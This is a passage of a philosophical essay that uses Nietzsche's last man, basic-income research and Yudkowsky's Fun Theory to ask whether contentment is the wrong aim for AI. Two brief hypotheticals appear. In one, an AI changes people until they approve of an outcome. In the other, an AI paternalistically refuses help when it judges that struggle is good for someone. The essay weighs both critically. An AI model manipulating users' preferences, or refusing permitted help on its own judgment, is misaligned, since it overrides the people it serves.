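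The reviewer prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, which is to have zones without the helpful machines, where a climber who falls into a crevasse dies. These zones would bring back the danger that the tightrope walker made his vocation. People would also have to decide whether a dying climber who changes his mind may call for rescue. The reviewer suggests that politics might therefore remain a source of meaning after material problems are gone.

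The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and redundant people would produce none. In another reply, which does not depend on games, Bostrom asks why it is not enough to love and appreciate the good, which people in his utopia could do more easily than we can. Hammerton objects, with some justification, that Bostrom does not systematically defend this theory against its rivals.

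But it fits the Prologue surprisingly well. Zarathustra loves the great venerators, and the last man has to ask what love is. A person who reveres something greater than himself is not a last man, even if he is useless. Without that reverence, even a busy person may well be one. The Independent quotes Bostrom's advice to ask which trajectory is best rather than which state, which loosely matches Zarathustra's image of longing as an arrow. But Bostrom also supposes that human nature would be fully malleable, and people who could edit their desires might not choose to keep that longing.

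### What people do with money they have not earned

Andreessen's remark about zoo animals is a prediction, and researchers have tested a small version of it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, without conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants' incomes averaged less than $29,000, according to CBS News, so the larger payment raised recipients' incomes by about 40%. Pathways to Work, a US government review of evidence on employment programmes, gives the study's design a high rating.

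Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and used the time mainly for leisure. Excluding the payments, their incomes fell relative to that group by about $1,500 a year in the first version of the paper and about $2,000 in the revision. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers found no significant effect on degrees, although younger recipients may have studied more. Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less* reports that some people used the money to start businesses or take risks with their careers. In University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, Vivalt estimates that perhaps only 1% of the transfers went on things like gambling, smoking and alcohol.

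These results should disappoint anyone who expected free money to produce a lot of new enterprise. Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities do not appear to have offset the fall in work. But working an hour and twenty minutes less a week is a very small step towards the last man's life. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less, with no statistically significant effect among everyone else. A single parent who does three fewer hours of paid work a week has probably not stopped aspiring to anything. Leisure can also mean playing the guitar or lying on the sofa, and the difference matters to Nietzsche's warning.

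Vivalt and colleagues also found that recipients of the money reported higher well-being in the first year but then fell back to the comparison group's level. This fits Fukuyama's view of desire better than it fits the last man's settled happiness.

Research on unemployment is less encouraging. After the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers borrowed only about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read. Marienthal was also desperately poor, so idleness may not have been the main cause. German survey data help to separate the effects of idleness from the disgrace of being unemployed. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they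 reached retirement, although the only change was that they were no longer expected to have a job.

None of this evidence comes from a society without necessary work, where nobody would be expected to work. OpenResearch's recipients lived among people with jobs, could hardly have lived on $1,000 a month, and knew that the payments would stop after three years, so they had good reasons to keep working. People who retire have usually grown up expecting to work, even if they later lost their jobs. A child whose parents and teachers had never needed to work would form ambitions from different examples, with or without help from Bostrom's leisure culture. Researchers also mostly record hours, income and satisfaction, and Zarathustra's last man would score fairly well on these measures because he works a little, is never poor and says that he is happy.

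## Does the last man show that contentment is the wrong goal for AI?

The last man says that he is happy, and companies that build AI systems can easily ask their users whether they are happy too. Reported satisfaction is therefore a tempting goal to give a machine. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. An AI that aims at human contentment could bring about a world of last men.
2. The people in that world would be content and would approve of it.
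3. That world would nevertheless be a bad outcome.
4. So contentment is the wrong aim for AI.

Few writers use Nietzsche's last man to argue that contentment is the wrong goal for AI. One who does, in the newsletter Dhokla Express, fears that builders with no will to transcend themselves will produce a superintelligence that sedates us, "a perfect, amplified image of the Last Man". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky shares the worry but does not use the last man in his main posts on utopia.

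### How an AI could produce last men

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answer they like better. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) points out that what people prefer and what is good for them often differ. Users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to an understanding of the problem. A system trained this way can push people towards the last man's life by removing one small strain after another, even if it isn't built on a theory of the good life.

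However, people may need some difficulty to be content. Fukuyama thinks comfort bores them, and if he is right, an AI that aimed at contentment would have to provide challenges. The argument then depends on whether the AI could more easily reduce people's need for challenge by getting them used to a less demanding life.

A very powerful system whose only goal was human contentment would probably not stop at last men, who still quarrel and worry about their stomachs, because it could make them more content by drugging them. Moderate pressure toward contentment, from millions of assistants that each make life a little easier, is more likely to produce last men. The argument therefore applies more to ordinary products than to an all-powerful machine.

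### Wireheading and the experience machine

Wireheading means stimulating a pleasure signal directly instead of achieving what the signal normally rewards. The name refers to electrodes in the brain. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into certain parts of their brains. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky describes a chemical version. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

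The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined something similar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His experience machine gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, believing it is all real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do things and not merely feel as if we had done them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with reality.

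Neither case describes the last man, because his pleasures are mild and he lives in the real world with real neighbours. The closest he comes to wireheading is the poison he occasionally takes for pleasant dreams, and if an AI refused to supply it, he would live much as before. Developers could forbid their systems to stimulate anyone's brain or deceive anyone about what is real, and still fill the world with last men.

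Nozick's remark about wanting to be a certain kind of person is closer to Zarathustra's complaint. But it relies on what people want to be, and the crowd in the market place shouted that they wanted to be last men.

### Whose approval counts?

A developer might try to rule out bad futures by requiring people's approval. If people are asked only afterwards, an AI could get their approval by changing them until they liked the result. Asking beforehand looks safer, and a hypothetical example shows how much it helps.

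Suppose Ana tells her assistant that she would love to play the piano. On the easy path, the assistant generates music to her taste whenever she hums a tune. On the hard path, it teaches her and she practises. At the end of each year, she rates her satisfaction out of 10. At the start and again three years later, she also rates each path out of 10 for how good a life it would give her.

| | Satisfaction reported over three years | Ana's rating at the start | Her rating after taking the easy path | Her rating after taking the hard path |
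|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy path | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Hard path | 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

If the developer scores the assistant on reported satisfaction, it will steer Ana to the easy path, which scores higher, 24 to 17. Counting more years would not change this, because if she stays at 8 on the easy path and 7 on the other, the gap grows by a point every year.

At the start, Ana prefers the hard path by 9 to 5, but her later preferences depend on what the assistant did. After three years of the easy path, she has lost interest in playing and prefers that path by 9 to 3. After three years of practice, she prefers the hard path by 9 to 2. She approves of whichever path she took, so the assistant cannot use her later approval to choose between them.

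The developer could combine the two, giving a weight *w* to Ana's rating at the start and 1 − *w* to the rating she would give each path after taking it. The hard path then scores 9*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9, and the easy path scores 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*, so the lessons score higher if her earlier wishes get any weight at all.

But a man in Zarathustra's crowd might rate the easy path 9 and the hard path 3 before he starts. If, like Ana, he would later rate whichever path he took 9, the easy path scores 9 and the hard path 9 − 6*w*, so the same rule gives him the last man's life. Counting earlier wishes protects only people who already long for something difficult.

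Real people's judgments also seem to depend on the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking students to imagine that they had been living in an experience machine all along and could now leave. Nearly half said they would stay. They may have valued the life they knew more than reality.

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should follow what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought longer. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, shows how difficult this could be when the machine is far more intelligent than the people it serves. He imagines humans who serve ants and set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question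 has an answer, because ants who could understand spaceflight would no longer be the same creatures. The council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants.

The same difficulty arises with the last man, though Conitzer doesn't mention him. The last man asks what longing is and blinks. An adviser who wants to know what he would choose if he understood longing has to imagine him feeling it, and would then be consulting the preferences of a different person.

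### Is the last man's life a bad one?

Approval therefore cannot settle whether a world of last men is a bad outcome. Anyone who calls it bad has to show what is wrong with the last men's lives, and contempt for them doesn't show that. They live long, are well informed and free of poverty, and choose how they die, and most people in history would have thought themselves lucky to live like this.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty accepted the last man more or less on these grounds. George Scialabba quotes him at length in Commonweal (2021), and both writers use Nietzsche's term. Rorty conceded that democratic societies have no higher aim than last men. He thought they should attempt nothing grander than "evening out people's chances of getting a little pleasure out of their lives", and that citizens with a taste for the sublime could pursue it in their own time. On this view, an AI should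 help people get what they want and should not try to improve their characters.

Scialabba broadly agrees, but he also takes seriously the philosopher William James's fear that people would go soft without war. James, a pacifist, proposed in 1910 that the state should conscript all young people for several years of hard physical work. An AI could do something similar by refusing to help whenever it judged that a struggle would be good for someone. Liberals would object that this is paternalistic. The AI's refusals would also be harder to resist than James's scheme, because voters can repeal a conscription law, but a company can change how its assistant treats people without asking anyone.

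Rorty's position has a weakness when applied to AI because it leaves greatness to private life, which assumes that public institutions will mostly stay out of it. A welfare state pays people a pension but doesn't help them write a poem, whereas an AI assistant may. The assistant needs some default response when a person struggles with a line, and whether it supplies the line or asks a question, it will influence what sort of writer the person becomes. Liberals can still insist that the person should choose the default, but they cannot assume that an assistant that only follows instructions will leave people's aspirations unchanged.

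A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in the end, can still object to unvarying contentment. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering throughout the living world by redesigning its biology. The EA Forum's *David Pearce* distinguishes his goal from permanent, maximal bliss. He wants "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss", in which people's moods would still rise and fall with events but never sink to misery. He told William Joy in a 2025 interview that "a more civilized signalling system" could replace pain. Someone whose worst days were as good as our best ones could still realize that his work was going badly when his mood dropped from wonderful to merely good.

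The people Pearce describes would hardly be last men. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, he imagines descendants who have the energy and initiative of a manic high but are also stable and resilient. He also reasons that if some people can be depressed all their lives, others could be happy all their lives. Nobody has built such a mind, and people who always feel good may stop trying. But if Pearce is right, ending pain need not end the ambition that Zarathustra pictures as a tight bowstring.

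Pearce's hedonism still gives the wrong reason for objecting to the last man, at least from Nietzsche's point of view. A hedonist can object that the last man's pleasures are small, but that objection would disappear if an AI made them enormous, even if he still longed for nothing.

Perfectionism holds that a good life consists in developing human excellence, whether or not this brings more pleasure. It implies that a life can be worse for lacking something nobody misses, which Zarathustra assumes but never argues for. But somebody has to decide what counts as excellence. Both the last man's wide knowledge and the courage of Nietzsche's murderous raiders might qualify. A perfectionist who gives no weight to pleasure must also prefer a miserable society of geniuses to a happy society of amateurs, and few people would want an AI to act on that preference.

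Even a designer who is uncertain about perfectionism, and doesn't know whether pleasure or excellence matters more, has a reason to avoid the world of last men. That world contains little of either compared with what advanced technology could provide.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) makes an eccentric proposal to give AI systems a theology in which the world is a simulation. Its goal for those systems is more cautious. They would protect the conditions for flourishing rather than maximise flourishing itself. These conditions include free choice, the use of one's own abilities, and varied lives. Comfort alone does not meet them, but they do not require adversity. Zarathustra's last men fail the variety condition because they are all the same. But if they all chose to become the same, an AI would have to override their freedom to restore variety.

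### Challenge without misery

In his Fun Theory, Yudkowsky tries to describe a future that people would enjoy living in after their problems are solved. He set it out in a series of blog posts, now on the forum LessWrong, and summarised it in January 2009 in *31 Laws of Fun*. In *High Challenge* he starts from the prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. Games also take effort, so programmers would write software to help with the hard parts. Making the games easier in the first place would be simpler, and the player would end up staring for ever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

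He concludes that utopians should replace low-quality work with high-quality work instead of trying to get rid of work. In a race, for example, it matters that the other runners are real, that nobody has fixed the result, and that the runner uses her own skill and willpower. He recommends goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. But he makes an exception for goals such as curing cancer. Someone who has worked on a cure for twenty years should still accept it if an alien superintelligence offers it for thirty dollars, because the patients' suffering outweighs any pleasure in solving the problem.

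This exception limits the inference from "a world of last men would be bad" to "contentment is the wrong aim". When people are in pain or danger, relief is what matters, and an AI should simply provide it. The argument shows at most that contentment is the wrong aim once people are safe and well, or that it is wrong as a system's only aim.

Yudkowsky thinks life can be challenging without being miserable. In *31 Laws of Fun* he suggests a world where touching a hot stove leaves a painful blister, but a two-second lapse of attention does not put anyone in a wheelchair for life. He leaves open whether ending pain altogether would be better. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* recommends Pearce's work as a more nuanced alternative to wireheading. But Yudkowsky insists that people should grow stronger over time and do things for themselves.

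Last men would not satisfy these rules, because they take care that their work never strains them, even though they have turned it into entertainment in a way that resembles Yudkowsky's advice. But the rules also allow a life of excellent games with no higher aim, so they exclude the last man's ease more reliably than his lack of longing.

Yudkowsky also gives people who prefer an easy life little reason to reject it. According to LessWrong's summary of the theory, people who imagine a future of constant peace and rest quickly conclude that nobody would want to live there. But Zarathustra's audience said they wanted such a life. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky writes that "a happy blob is not what, being human, I wish to become". That wish is a good reason for him to refuse, but it gives no reason to people who don't share it.

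Yudkowsky thinks letting everyone choose is not a complete answer, because a way around a challenge makes it feel less real, even to someone who refuses to use it. A climber may enjoy a mountain less if a machine keeps offering to lift her to the top. But removing the offer restricts the people who want it. Yudkowsky prefers to choose good general rules that apply to everyone equally, so that no superior mind has to arrange individual lives. This reduces paternalism, though someone still has to choose the rules.

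### What developers now write

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic calls it a crucial part of training but admits that Claude may not always live up to it. The company wants Claude to give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude should not flatter people, and should not encourage them to rely on it when this is against their genuine interest.

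Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can just supply it. This changes if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also lists supporting a person's growth among the signs of real care.

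Ana has said that she wants to play, so an assistant that followed these passages would teach her. The man from the crowd has not expressed such a wish, and on reflection he would probably endorse his reliance on AI, since he sees nothing wrong with an easy life. Claude could encourage him to grow, but it would have to stop when the encouragement became paternalistic. The constitution therefore forbids Claude to turn people into last men against their considered wishes, but it does not rule out last men who are happy that way.

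Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, go further and want developers to build systems that actively support human flourishing. They write that good lives may include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes even suffering. They would judge an assistant by whether it helps a user finish a task while learning the skills to do it alone next time. Researchers would follow users over long periods to see whether their autonomy, skill and resilience increased.

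These measurements would reveal a last man whom a satisfaction survey would miss. They would also improve on tests that score single replies. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), for example, scores replies partly on whether they consider long-term effects and encourage introspection. An assistant could give Ana such replies for three years while she forgot she had ever wanted to play.

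But Laukkonen and colleagues also want flourishing to be "user-authored". Users and communities would decide what the system should pursue, and people who want an assistant that just follows instructions could have one. The last man would presumably choose that assistant, so their proposal does not exclude him either. They recognise the difficulty and ask when an AI might be justified in resisting what someone says he wants for the sake of his long-term flourishing, but they leave that question to future research.
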